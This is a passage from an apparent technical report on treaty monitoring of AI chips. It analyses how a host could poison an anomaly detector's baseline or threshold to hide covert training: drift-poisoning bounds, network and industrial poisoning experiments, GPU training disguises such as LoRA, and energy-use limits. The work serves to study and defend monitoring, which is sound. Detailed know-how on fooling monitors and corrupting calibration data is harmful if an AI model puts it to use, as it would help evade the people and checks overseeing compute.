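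Honest windows pull the center back. On average, the planted windows push it forward by ν/n radii at each step, while the honest ones pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The pull grows as the center moves away, and the two balance when

D = ν / (1 − ν).

The expected displacement rises toward this value and never passes it, however long the attack lasts. Random variation around the expected displacement shrinks as the memory grows, so luck doesn't help the attacker much. In a simulation with ν = 0.05, a memory of 100,000 and half a million steps, the center followed the predicted curve closely.

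If the attacker supplies 5% of the data, the ceiling is 0.053 radii, far too little to reach the training signature in the example. At 50% the ceiling is 1 radius, and moving the baseline 2 radii takes a share of more than two-thirds. The ceiling is 9 radii at 90% and 99 radii at 99%. If the attacker supplies all the data, nothing pulls the baseline back, so the displacement has no ceiling and is again i/n.

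Kloft and Laskov rightly describe the ceiling as a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound for unlimited memory, but it depends on honest data from other people. A treaty monitor that learns only from the host's chips has none. Kloft and Laskov thought that assumption too pessimistic for network security, but it is the ordinary case for a treaty. The host's ordinary jobs can't replace the honest data, since the host can reshape them or stop running them at any time. Outside customers' jobs in a commercial cloud might serve in part, although the operator still decides where and when they run. A government facility may have no outside customers.

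An inspector could supply the missing honest share of the learning data with recordings of known workloads. The host's share must stay below one-third to hold the displacement below 0.5 radii, and below about 9% to hold it below 0.1. But the recordings that limit drift poisoning would also weaken the adaptation that updating was meant to provide. If the host supplies 9% of the learning data and its honest signature shifts, the center moves by only 9% of the shift. Limits on drift from a frozen reference, which belong with the calibration procedure, face the same trade-off.

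### Watching for false alarms

The ceiling also depends on the monitor continuing to accept every honest window, an assumption that Kloft and Laskov later drop. As the center moves away, honest windows on the far side start to fall outside the radius. The monitor discards them, so they stop pulling the center back and the drift speeds up.

But those rejected windows are also a warning. If the monitor also flags scores that are too low, the starting false-alarm rate in the single-score example is about 2%. A displacement of 0.61 would then leave 18% of honest windows below the lower edge. Kloft and Laskov propose watching the false-alarm rate and going back to a safe earlier baseline when it passes a limit α. The ceiling then becomes

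D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With a 5% share and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058, slightly above the 0.053 when the monitor accepts all honest windows. In their tests, a 0.5% limit was high enough that it didn't keep switching off updates during normal operation.

The warning appears only if someone keeps doing the old work. A host that supplies every window can move all its permitted jobs along with the center, and the monitor will never flag any of them. This matches the formula, in which the ceiling disappears as ν approaches 1, whatever the value of α. An inspector could partly restore the warning by occasionally running a known permitted job that the host can't alter. If the monitor starts flagging that job, the baseline has moved away from it.

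### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their theory on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute. They used 2,950 of these requests as normal data, along with 69 attacks from 20 real exploits (inputs that take advantage of flaws in web software). Other researchers have since tried slow poisoning on network and industrial detectors.

In the full-control test, the monitor learned from 250 normal requests, with the radius set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Each new request it added replaced the most similar stored one. The attacker succeeded after replacing 2% to 35% of the stored requests (5 to 88 requests). The center moved roughly half as fast as the i/n formula predicts. Kloft and Laskov attribute this to approximations in building the attack, because each planted point had to correspond to a real request.

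For partial control, they used 1,000 normal requests and calculated the share of traffic that an attacker would need for each exploit. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the edge, and the required share ranged from 5.5% for the nearest to 15.2% for the most distant. In their simulations, the attack on the nearest exploit succeeded with 6% of the traffic and failed with 4.5%, while the attack on the most distant succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%.

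The agreement is close, but every displacement in these tests was under 0.2 radii. Only the simulations on artificial data moved the center by several radii, and training may be further from inference than these exploits were from normal requests. Kloft and Laskov also expected the required traffic to make an attack on a busy website extremely expensive, but a host that already owns the chips and runs the jobs faces no comparable cost.

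### Where the model is too simple

The model has a single center, but a data center runs several kinds of permitted work. One sphere around decode, prefill and idle time must be wide, and it might contain the forbidden signature from the start. Separate baselines for each kind of work fit more tightly and put the forbidden work more radii away, but each rests on fewer windows, so fewer planted windows can move it. A baseline that holds 500 windows moves two radii after 1,000 planted ones, which takes a little over eight hours. A more flexible shape doesn't remove the problem, since Kloft and Laskov show that their results carry over to kernels, a mathematical method that lets the same detector trace complicated boundaries.

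They also assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, the learned data and the current center. This is standard in computer security, where a defense should not depend on keeping its design secret. A host would know the data because it supplied them, but it might not know which features the inspector computes or exactly where the radius ends. Since a mistake would raise an alarm and perhaps bring an inquiry, the host would have to stay short of the edge. The assumption therefore overstates the host's speed, though only modestly with fixed memory. If the host moved only halfway to the edge each time, a displacement of 2 would take 40,000 windows with fixed memory, or two weeks instead of one. With unlimited memory it would take about 536,000 windows, or six months instead of three weeks.

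In the model, the attacker can also place a window anywhere within the radius. A real host can produce only signatures that some job creates on real chips, and if it wants to avoid false labels, that job must be permitted. There may be no permitted job at the right distance in the right direction. The model therefore again overstates what the host can do, by an amount that can't be calculated from the geometry. The web tests suggest a factor of about two, but they used text requests, which an attacker can edit far more freely than a chip's power draw.

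Other simplifications make the model understate the danger. It assumes an honest starting baseline, but a host that supplied the first recordings need not have provided one. If the host had already doubled the spread in the single-score example, the average training window would lie inside the edge before any drift began. The model also keeps the radius fixed. Kimpson's monitor set a percentile threshold at calibration, and if a monitor reset such a threshold at each update, the host could widen the spread while moving the center.

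## Experiments with poisoned anomaly detectors

Few working detectors are as simple as one center and one radius, so the formulas need checking against experiments. Researchers have poisoned detectors on a computer network and on industrial plants, and their results seem to contradict each other. On the network, slow poisoning cut the detection rate from 96% to about 50% in three weeks. At a water-treatment plant, a similar attack mostly failed, but it mostly worked after the same researchers and a colleague redesigned it. None of these experiments involved AI chips, and the main ones date from 2008 to 2022.

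### Unusual traffic on a backbone network

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) used traffic records from Abilene, a backbone network that joined 12 sites. The records gave the traffic volume on each of 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 readings per link each week.

The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so four directions were enough to describe normal activity. The detector raised an alarm if the residual, the part of the traffic those four directions could not explain, was too large.

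The attacker in this experiment wants to flood a victim with traffic along one route without setting off the alarm. During the week before, the attacker controls the site where the route starts and adds useless traffic in uneven amounts. The detector trains on that week's data and so treats big swings on this route as normal, and the later flood leaves only a small residual. A host that widens the spread of its calibration data gets the same effect, except that the attacker widens it only in the direction the flood will take.

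With clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. An average of 4% more traffic on the links along the route doubled that rate, and 10% more raised it to 24%. In the slow version, which the researchers named Boiling Frog, the attacker increased the traffic volume by about 5% a week over several weeks. After three weeks, a flood had a 50% chance of passing unnoticed. Describing normal traffic with more than four directions didn't help. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* confirms that the slow attack needs far less added traffic and only moderately more time.

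Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) analyzed the attacks in more detail in *ANTIDOTE*. The attacks worked even though the detector removed any anomalies it had flagged before retraining each week, so this precaution alone doesn't stop a patient attacker. They also compared attackers who knew nothing about the traffic, attackers who knew the current volume on their own link, and attackers who knew the current and future volume on every link and could add traffic anywhere. They called the last case unrealistic and included it only to find the limits of the attack. A treaty host comes close to having that attacker's knowledge and control, since it plans the jobs and can run them on any of its chips. The host can also stop ordinary work at any time, whereas the network attacker could add traffic but not delay or discard anyone else's.

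ANTIDOTE is their replacement for the original detector. Ordinary PCA finds the directions with the largest variance, which a few extreme readings can greatly inflate. ANTIDOTE instead finds the directions with the largest median absolute deviation, the same robust measure of spread that the median-based threshold uses. It also sets its alarm threshold using a distribution with longer tails than a bell curve, because the residuals on real traffic had longer tails.

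With moderate amounts of added traffic, the original detector did little better than random guessing. Poisoning had little effect on ANTIDOTE, which rejected a larger share of the contaminated data and protected nearly all the routes through the network. Without any poisoning, ANTIDOTE's two error rates were almost the same as the original's. An inspector would therefore lose little by using a robust method like this, even if it failed to stop the host.

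But the network attacker disturbed one route while other people's traffic continued as usual. A host that varies all its jobs leaves no majority of untampered data, so ANTIDOTE would fail against it for the same reason as the median-based threshold.

The original detector was also a fairly weak target. *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (Ringberg, Soule and colleagues) used a week of measurements from Abilene and a second backbone, Geant, and found PCA hard to tune even without an attacker. The 50% evasion rate may therefore be partly due to the choice of PCA. Ten years after the ANTIDOTE paper, *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) still reported that the robust version resisted poisoning and raised fewer false alarms than ordinary PCA when poisoned. Four of the original researchers wrote the chapter, so it is not independent confirmation.

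### A water plant that seemed to resist

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) used recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The plant recorded 51 signals every second over seven days of normal operation and four days when attackers interfered with it 36 times.

The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from it. Because it is trained only on data from normal operation, it rebuilds normal readings well and abnormal ones badly, and a large enough error sets off the alarm. Kravchik and Shabtai set the error threshold at 0.2, on a scale where normal readings ran from 0 to 1. The detector was periodically retrained, using only data that had not raised an alarm.

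In these experiments, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, including its learned parameters and retraining schedule, but could falsify only sensor readings. The plant's controller received the same false readings as the detector. In a typical attack, a sensor reports a low water level when the tank is full, so the controller keeps the water running and the tank overflows. To prepare, the attacker feeds in false readings that gradually approach the planned ones, each of which must pass the current detector. The poisoned detector must also not raise false alarms on ordinary data.

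Ten of the recorded attacks suited this test. Most pushed a sensor far outside its normal range, and at full size no poisoning could hide them. Kravchik and Shabtai therefore shrank the attacks to find sizes that poisoning could hide, but succeeded with only four.

| Falsified reading | Size of recorded attack | Largest size hidden | Poisoned sequences needed | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
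| Tank level falls gradually | 0.89 | 0.55 | 2 | Two more sensors |
| Tank level set low | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0 | Threshold of 0.1 |
| Tank level set high | 0.58 | 0.40 | 1 | Two more sensors |
| Tank level set very low | 1.21 | 0.40 | 1 | Two more sensors |

The second attack needed no poisoning because the detector already missed an attack of that size, so poisoning made the difference in only three of the four cases. In those three, the detector monitored only the falsified sensor and one related signal, and it resisted the attacks once it monitored two more. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that the detector was resilient to all ten attacks.

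Their main explanation was that water level, inflow, valves and pumps in a plant obey the same physical laws, so a false level that disagrees with a true flow reading stands out. To accept the false level, the detector would have to unlearn a relationship that also governs the normal data, and it would then raise false alarms on normal readings. Another possible reason they suggested was that the network was small and had little spare capacity to learn an exception.

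In tests on artificial signals, an attack that kept a reading within its usual range was much easier to hide than one that pushed it past its usual maximum. The amount of poisoned data needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the attack, as Kloft and Laskov's formula for a fixed memory predicts for their much simpler detector. If the first result carries over to data centers, covert training that draws no more power than the highest-power permitted job will be easier to hide than training that draws more.

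### The same plant, poisoned

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) returned to SWaT in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, using seven of the attacks, and got very different results. The attacker still controlled one sensor, and the detector monitored three or four signals. They tested two methods of computing the poisoned readings and four sequence lengths (the number of consecutive readings the detector processed together). Poisoning succeeded in 45 of the 56 combinations of attack, method and sequence length. The simpler method hid six of the seven attacks at every sequence length, and the seventh only at the shortest.

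Two of these attacks, which set the level of the same tank high and very low, match attacks in the table. In 2020, the detector with two extra sensors resisted even a falsified change of a quarter of the normal range. In 2021, a detector with the same four signals, threshold and sequence length accepted a change as large as the whole range after one or two poisoned sequences.

Several things changed between the two studies, so it is hard to say which mattered. The second study's detector had a different final layer and was trained until its error was ten times smaller. In the first study, the researchers took the falsified readings from recorded attacks, so they did not know what the sensors would otherwise have shown. In the second, they simulated each attack by altering normal recordings, so they knew the original readings. Together, the studies show most clearly that a failed poisoning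 attempt is weak evidence of safety, since the same researchers later found a better attack that worked.

On artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues found that an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept almost any target, except those outside the range that the network's final layer could output. They capped most tests at 300 rounds, arguing that a long attack is impractical because normal changes in the plant would undo the poisoning and a human operator might notice it. Neither obstacle would stop a treaty host, because its own staff operate the machines and decide when the normal work changes.

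They also tried three defenses. Lowering the threshold made poisoning take longer and sometimes prevented it, and on the SWaT data they could lower the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Longer sequences also helped but slightly reduced accuracy. The F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.846 with single readings to 0.824 with sequences of 40.

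The third defense ran two detectors side by side, one with short sequences and one with long ones, and raised an alarm if either did. On artificial signals, hiding a medium-sized attack took 8 poisoned samples against the short detector alone, 5 against the long one, and 62 against the pair. The original training data was as long as 10 such samples, so the attacker needed about six times as much poisoned data as original data. If that ratio held for a monitor trained on 10,000 windows of 30 seconds, the host would need about three weeks of poisoned data, which it could still supply if it had a year to prepare.

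### A plant that reacts to the poison

In a running plant, the controllers respond to false readings and change everything else, an important difficulty that static recordings leave out. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, tested this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard computer simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements. The attacker again controlled one sensor and wanted to force the plant to shut down after the tampering had ended.

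Poisoning this plant was much harder than poisoning a recording. The controllers corrected small disturbances, while large ones shut the plant down at once and exposed the attack. Poisoned readings could also cause an early shutdown. The researchers had to train one model to predict how the other signals would respond and another to predict whether the plant would shut down.

With these models, the researchers hid all four attacks they tried. Before poisoning, the detector raised between 73 and 349 alerts per attack. After 4 to 11 poisoned samples, it raised none for three of the attacks and 71 for the fourth, too late to give the operators useful warning. The interdependence of the signals therefore made the attacks harder to prepare but did not protect the detector.

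The extended study added recordings from a water-distribution testbed and data from a simulated distribution network. Poisoning succeeded in seven of eight combinations of method and sequence length on each. The study also found some evidence that keeping the detector's design secret can help the inspector. In all the earlier tests, the attacker knew the detector in detail. On artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues computed the poison against an autoencoder and fed it to a detector with a different architecture, a convolutional network. The second detector still caught the attack in all 70 combinations of settings.

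Smaller differences between the detectors gave less protection. When only the training algorithm differed, between 28% and 40% of the successful poisonings still worked. Poison built for short sequences usually worked on longer ones too, though seldom the other way round. Poisoning also affected the convolutional network, whose error on the attack fell by about as much as the autoencoder's. It might have missed the attack if its initial margin had been smaller or if more poison had been used. An inspector who keeps the choice of detector secret therefore gains some protection, but shouldn't rely on secrecy alone.

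### Which limits would apply to a host

Physical constraints are the most promising reason to expect resistance, but they work mainly against forgery. The attacker at the water plant changes a number while the water does something else, and another sensor can expose the mismatch. When a host runs a shaped workload, the chip really draws the power, fills the memory and sends the traffic, so the readings agree and extra sensors would find no mismatch. Extra sensors still help against false counter readings, because an inspector can compare a chip's own report with a current probe. They also add measurements on which a permitted job can differ from forbidden training, which could leave the host with fewer suitable jobs.

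Kravchik and colleagues could write any value into the sensor they controlled. A host with a reliable probe on its chips needs a permitted job for each step, so the industrial experiments overstate what it could do in this respect. But a host can rehearse on spare chips of the same type, whereas the chemical-plant attack needed special models to predict the response.

The 2009 network detector and the industrial detectors all excluded flagged data from retraining, so this practice does not explain why the studies disagree. It forces the attacker to poison the data gradually but has little other effect. An inspector should still adopt it, and should also investigate the flagged data instead of only discarding it.

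A second restriction in the industrial tests, that the poisoned detector had to keep accepting the old normal data, probably mattered more. It helped block large attacks in the 2020 study. Plant operators keep doing the same work after the poisoning, so a detector that rejected the old data would raise false alarms and alert them. A host can avoid this restriction by retiring the old jobs, which also removes the false-alarm warning during drift poisoning.

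The experiments differ most from a treaty inspection in how much the attacker controls. The network attacker held one of 12 sites, and the industrial attacker held one sensor. A state that runs the entire facility chooses all the jobs, supplies all the learning data, and can take as long as it likes. The 2026 robustness study of industrial detectors mentioned earlier, in which the calibration data stay clean, also gives its attacker less control than a treaty host would have. The successful attacks matter more to an inspector than the failed ones, because most of the restrictions that made poisoning difficult would not apply to a host.

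## How much a false baseline can hide on AI chips

The network and industrial experiments involved no AI chips, but three studies from 2026 measured GPUs directly. They show how well a monitor with an honest baseline can tell training from other work, and therefore how much a host would have to distort the baseline to hide training. If permitted work already looks much like training, a small change may be enough to hide it.

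### How close permitted work comes to training

Some ordinary inference resembles training even when no one is disguising anything. Rahman and Tajdari compared the two by arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. They ran 286 non-training configurations on one model of GPU, and 101 of them (35.3%) fell within the range for training. Language-model prefill matched training almost exactly at one level of numerical precision. These were deliberately hard cases, so the share would be different in a typical data center. But an inspector who relied on this measure alone could not distinguish training from much of the inference that a treaty permits.

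Patterns over time separate training from inference much better. In a training step, the chip runs the model forward on some data, works backward to find how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. Inference needs only the forward pass. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* identifies the update as the most recognizable part, because memory speed probably limits it and the chip draws less power while it runs. The study used a current probe to make 930 five-second recordings on one Nvidia H200 GPU. They covered 17 openly available language models, each in training and in inference, and 25 non-AI workloads. The study's classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not learned from. All the inference was prefill, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier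 works on decode.

Kimpson's anomaly detector, which learned only from declared work, gives a more direct measure of the gap. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while windows of training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The ranges overlapped only because of the first window of each decode run. With the threshold at 0.629, the detector caught every window of the hidden training run that came closest to declared work, the lowest of which scored 0.658. When Kimpson resampled the honest calibration recordings, the threshold moved between 0.545 and 0.641, so chance variation alone could shrink the margin to 0.017. A host that chose the recordings would need to raise the threshold only slightly further to hide the run's lowest-scoring window.

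### Disguised training against an honest baseline

Rahman and Tajdari's overall accuracy of 98.2% covers both open and disguised training. On runs it had not learned from, their classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else. These are averages, and results varied widely between disguises. The table groups their 20 families of disguise by class and compares a classifier that had learned only from honest workloads with one that had also learned from disguises other than the one being tested.

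| Class of disguise | Families | Detection after learning only honest work | Detection after learning other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered chip utilization | 6 | 0–96% | 59–100% |
| Reduced memory use | 1 | 18% | 98% |
| Imitation of other workloads | 2 | 18–36% | 99–100% |
| Training presented as inference | 3 | 52–100% | 87–100% |
| Combined methods | 2 | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Training spread over several GPUs | 4 | 72–100% | over 99% |
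| Designed with knowledge of the classifier | 2 | not tested | 43–87% |

In the first of the five rounds, the classifier trained only on honest work had detection rates ranging from 6% to 96%. A classifier trained on examples of a particular disguise caught that disguise every time. Its detection rate averaged 95.2% on disguises it had not seen, or 92.2% including those designed with knowledge of the classifier. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* gives this average as 98.2%, but that figure is the overall accuracy. Detection stayed below 90% for five of the 20 families.

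The hardest family, at 43%, combined knowledge of the classifier with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small number of parameters. Rahman and Tajdari call an adversary with that knowledge a "disaster scenario", comparable to a developer who infiltrates the regulator and steals the classifier. Under a treaty, the host might not have to steal the classifier, because neither side is likely to accept a monitoring device that it can't examine. Inspectors should therefore probably treat the bottom row of the table as the normal case.

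The current-probe study tested four disguises on all 17 language models, which added 680 recordings. Ranges are 95% intervals across the models. A detector trained only on the 930 honest recordings caught 100% of one disguise, 74–92% of another, 80–100% of a third and only 30–74% of the fourth, which again used LoRA. When the detector was trained on three disguises and tested on the remaining one, detection rose to at least 99% for every disguise except LoRA, where it reached 48–88%. A detector trained on all four disguises but tested on a new language model caught 86–100% of the LoRA runs, so a new disguise reduced detection more than a new model did.

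An extra rule that looked for the brief drop in power during the parameter update raised detection of the LoRA disguise to 98–100%, but the host's recordings could undo such a gain. The rule flags a recording if the drop is deeper than a threshold, and the researchers chose the lowest threshold that flagged none of their inference and non-AI recordings. This was between 0.32 and 0.47, depending on the detector, while the disguised runs had a median depth of about 0.68. If the host had supplied the permitted recordings, a single one with a drop deeper than 0.68 and a similar frequency pattern would have raised the threshold enough for the rule to miss about half of the disguised runs.

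All of these tests measured evasion, not poisoning, because the researchers had made and labeled the recordings honestly. The detection rates are therefore what a monitor can achieve when nobody has tampered with its examples. Leaving disguised training out of those examples was enough to reduce detection to zero for one family. Including it with the label "inference" would probably be worse, but neither study tried this.

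### Fitting on site or elsewhere

An inspector who distrusts the host's recordings can fit the monitor to recordings from other machines. Rahman and Tajdari tested this by fitting their classifier to eight GPU models and applying it to a ninth, repeating the test for each of the nine. It was 100% accurate on every model except Nvidia's B200, for which they report 99.4% in the text and 99.80% in the results table, a difference too small to matter here. These accuracies appear to be for undisguised work, which is easier to classify.

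The result also depended on which GPUs the classifier was trained on. A classifier trained on only one data center GPU was over 90% accurate on other data center GPUs, but one trained on a consumer GPU was often less than 50% accurate on data center GPUs. An inspector would therefore need access to a range of chips.

A monitor can fail to transfer for reasons other than a change of chip. Kimpson compared detectors on a single H200, using 23.4 hours of recordings and a small language model with 168 million parameters. Three of them were classifiers, two trained on work from the monitored chip and one on separate recordings that followed the design of the current-probe study. The table gives their results on the hidden run that came closest to declared work, with false alarms measured on single windows of decode.

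| Detector | What it learned from | Detection of the closest hidden run | False alarms on decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector | Declared work | 100% | 0.6% |
| Classifier | Declared work, open training, non-AI work and other disguises | 100% | 1.5% |
| Classifier without disguises | Declared work, open training and non-AI work | 100% | 5.3% |
| Classifier from separate recordings | Training, inference and non-AI work, recorded separately | 0.6% | 0.0% |

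The anomaly detector did as well as the best classifier, even though it was given no examples of training. As continuous monitors, both caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid within declared inference, and the anomaly detector had a median delay of three seconds. It raised no false alarms during declared decode, while the classifier raised three. But the decode lasted less than half an hour in total, so the data are consistent with a rate as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour for the anomaly detector. The classifier's weakest result was 76%, on one run with irregular timing.

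The classifier trained on separate recordings missed nearly all of the hidden run and flagged every prefill window. All of its recordings were made with the same GPU and probe, so the errors came from differences in the workloads and recording sessions.

Kimpson also refitted the current-probe study's two classifiers to their original data and applied them to the new recordings. The one trained only on honest work missed the closest hidden run entirely and flagged 2.4% of prefill windows. The one also trained on the disguises caught the hidden run but flagged all of the prefill. An inspector could not have told from the fitting data which result to expect. Some of the discrepancy may come from Kimpson's recording equipment, which differed from the original study's and didn't fully reproduce its accuracy.

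Fitting on site removes these errors, but the inspector has to trust the recordings used for the fit. Kimpson's results assume that the recordings include every declared workload, that nothing undeclared ran while they were being made, and that they span several sessions. Kimpson met the second condition by running all the jobs, and warns that real inspectors would need recordings made while the operator cannot train. Baker and colleagues would record permitted work on the inspectors' own chips, so the host would not supply the recordings, but the fit would again have to transfer to the host's chips.

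A classifier that learns from labeled examples of training still has this dependence. Kimpson set the classifiers' thresholds from the same calibration windows of declared work as the anomaly detector's. The main classifier gave 98.8% of those windows a score of exactly zero, so its threshold was also zero. Once it had recognized a window as AI work, a single vote for training among the 500 decision trees in its second stage was enough to flag it. This made the classifier very sensitive, but if just over 5% of the calibration windows had scored high, the threshold would have risen to match those scores. To prevent the host from influencing the classifier at all, an inspector would have to both fit it and set its threshold with data from elsewhere.

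The host doesn't choose the errors that come from fitting a monitor elsewhere, so it would have to find them. An inspector can make that harder by limiting the host's chances to test the monitor. But a host that supplies the baseline can decide in advance where the blind spot will be.

### Training recorded as permitted work

Kimpson's study also includes exploratory tests of a corrupted baseline, the closest thing so far to an experiment on poisoning a monitor of AI chips. In one test, Kimpson added windows of undisguised training to the 340 calibration windows that set the threshold. With 18 added windows, detection of the closest hidden run fell from 100% to zero, and 18 is the number that the percentile arithmetic for the first calibration predicts. It took four windows (20 seconds of recording) at a 1% false-alarm setting and 38 at 10%.

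The failure produced no warning, since false alarms on declared work became rarer as the threshold rose. Running known training as a check would not have revealed it either, because the monitor still flagged at least 99.66% of undisguised training windows. The only training it could no longer detect was training that resembled declared work more closely. Such a check is useful only if the known training resembles declared work as closely as the training a host would try to hide.

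In a separate test, Kimpson left the threshold recordings alone and added windows of training to the 680 that defined the baseline. With 50 added, 7% of the total, the monitor missed a full fine-tuning run entirely but still caught every window of a LoRA run. Detection of the closest hidden run fell more slowly, to a median of 35% after 500 added windows and to zero after 1,000, when training made up 60% of the baseline. This agrees with the image classifier experiment, in which contamination did little harm unless it resembled the later attack. On this evidence, corrupting the threshold takes far less data than corrupting the baseline and requires less advance knowledge of the run to be hidden.

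The recordings in these tests carried false labels, but under a treaty that allowed small fine-tuning jobs, accurate records of those jobs could have had the same effect. Kimpson did not test shaped workloads, but did find that correctly labeled, permitted work can blind a detector. Kimpson built a baseline from decode alone and set the threshold using both decode and idle time. Idle windows looked very unusual against this baseline, so the threshold rose to 0.786, and the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes while raising no alarms on declared work. In this case, testing the monitor on known training exposed the fault, because it flagged only 0.17% of that training. A host might create the same mismatch by introducing a new permitted workload after the inspectors had recorded the baseline but before they set the threshold.

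None of these GPU studies tested a host that knew the detector and chose the recordings itself. Kimpson took the added training from existing runs without adapting it, so an adversary could probably blind the monitor with less of it, or hide a wider range of work. However, a reliable check on what the chip was running would have exposed the added training. It is still unknown whether permitted jobs alone could move the threshold as far under a treaty that bans all training. The effect of scale is also unknown, since Kimpson used one chip and a model thousands of times smaller than the largest systems.

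### What energy use can rule out

Rahman and Tajdari offer a physical reason to expect that monitors will win in the end. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as inference on it. A host can spread that energy use over time or train less, but it can't eliminate the extra energy use without eliminating the training. Their measurements on a desktop computer give this argument some support. Several disguises that worked against the chip's own counters made the rest of the computer work harder. Power draw beyond the GPU rose to between 180 and 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary work, and a meter at the wall socket recorded the increase.

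The argument depends on comparing energy use for the same amount of text, but a power meter doesn't measure text. A chip that draws 400 watts might be training on a little text or running inference on a lot of it. To use energy use as evidence, the inspector must know how much permitted work the chip did and how much energy that work should have taken.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much uncertainty this leaves. They assume that the declared work really ran and that the inspector can trust the meter. The energy over a period is then the sum of the declared operations, any hidden operations and overhead such as cooling and idle power. The host can hide work in the difference between the most energy that the declared work could plausibly have used and the least that it needed. Hidden work must also fit into the time that the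 declared work leaves free. As a share of the machine's capacity, the most it could hide is

β = the smaller of [h(r_hi − r_lo) + ΔP/F] / r_cov and (1 − h)γ,

where h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_hi and r_lo are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and r_cov is the lowest energy per hidden operation. ΔP is the uncertainty in overhead power, F is the chip's peak rate of declared operations, and γ is how many times faster it can run the hidden ones.

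On an Nvidia A100 GPU, declared operations in a common number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, depending mainly on the data. Hidden operations in a faster, less precise format used as little as 0.51 picojoules. The overhead uncertainty was 41.2 watts, and γ was 2. With 42% of the chip declared, β is 1.16, so the meter cannot rule out more hidden work than the whole chip could have done in the declared format. If the hidden work has to use the same format as the declared work, the maximum is 0.66.

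These are upper limits, because a host might not be able to achieve the most favorable value of every quantity at once. But Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41. The limit fell to 0.059 only under the tightest restrictions, which include letting the inspector rerun the declared work under the conditions observed on the chip.

Poisoning matters here too, because the expected energy use of declared work is itself a baseline. If the inspector takes it from the host's recordings, the host benefits from making its permitted work look energy-intensive. Suppose the work used 2.19 picojoules per operation during calibration and 1.10 afterwards. The host could then use about half of the expected energy for hidden operations without changing the total on the meter. The physical energy requirements of training constrain the host only if the inspector learns how much energy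 permitted work uses from another source.

A weaker form of the argument is that hiding wastes so much computing power that nobody would do it. In the current-probe study, disguises cut training speed by 28.1% to 69.3%, so a run that would take 90 days undisguised would take 125 to 293 days on the same chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, which simulated a meter on a whole facility, reports that the strongest disguise needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result in small-scale training. That disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the overhead is unviable at the scale of the largest models.

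That may be true for a company selling AI services in a competitive market. A state that breaks a treaty for military advantage has different motives, and Scher and Thiergart already allowed for a government that would accept a slower run or more chips. The state can also tolerate more delay if the treaty is holding back its rivals. The waste still limits how much training can happen before the next inspection, and the extra chips give inspectors something else to look for, but hiding is still possible.

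A false baseline also avoids much of the waste, because the host does most of the extra work during calibration. At a speed loss of 55%, typical for some of the disguises in the current-probe study, the 90-day run takes 200 days. Shaping all the work on the same chips for a one-week calibration visit takes up at most seven days of chip time, and less if the jobs are useful. A monitor that keeps updating could require more work from the host, but that work need not grow with the length of the hidden run.

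*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* does not consider a host that runs jobs with the rhythm of training without actually training, because a host trying to hide training gains nothing by producing evidence of it. That is correct once the monitor is operating, but during calibration the same jobs would raise the detection threshold. The study set its own threshold using simulated data with no dominant training run, and it notes that a real inspector would need either recordings known to be free of training or artificial ones generated from each new measurement.

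A poisoned baseline cannot change the limit on free capacity, which does not depend on the host's recordings. In the formula, β falls to zero as h reaches 1, because a chip fully occupied with declared work has no time left for anything else. However, the host can still claim work that it never ran, so the limit is only as reliable as the inspector's proof that the declared work took place.

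## Cases where the inspected party supplied the reference

In the GPU experiments, the researchers acted as both host and inspector, so nobody gained anything from a distorted baseline. Elsewhere, companies and governments with much to gain have supplied the reference data that others used to check them. The closest match to a poisoned baseline comes from an electricity market in New England, where regulators found that two paper mills had inflated the record of their normal consumption to collect payments for reducing it.

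### Five days that set a baseline

In demand response, a grid operator pays large customers to use less electricity when supply is short at peak hours. To pay for a reduction, the operator must estimate how much the customer would otherwise have used, which no meter can record. ISO New England, which runs the grid in six US states, used a baseline as this estimate in a program it began in 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the wholesale electricity markets, describes the program's rules in its *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Competitive Energy Services (CES), a consulting firm.

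For each hour of the day, the baseline was the customer's average draw from the grid over its first five business days in the program. The customer then offered reductions a day in advance. For each hour covered by an offer that ISO New England accepted,

payment = price × (baseline − metered draw).

A customer with a baseline of 19 megawatts (MW) and a draw of 16 MW collected payment for 3 MW.

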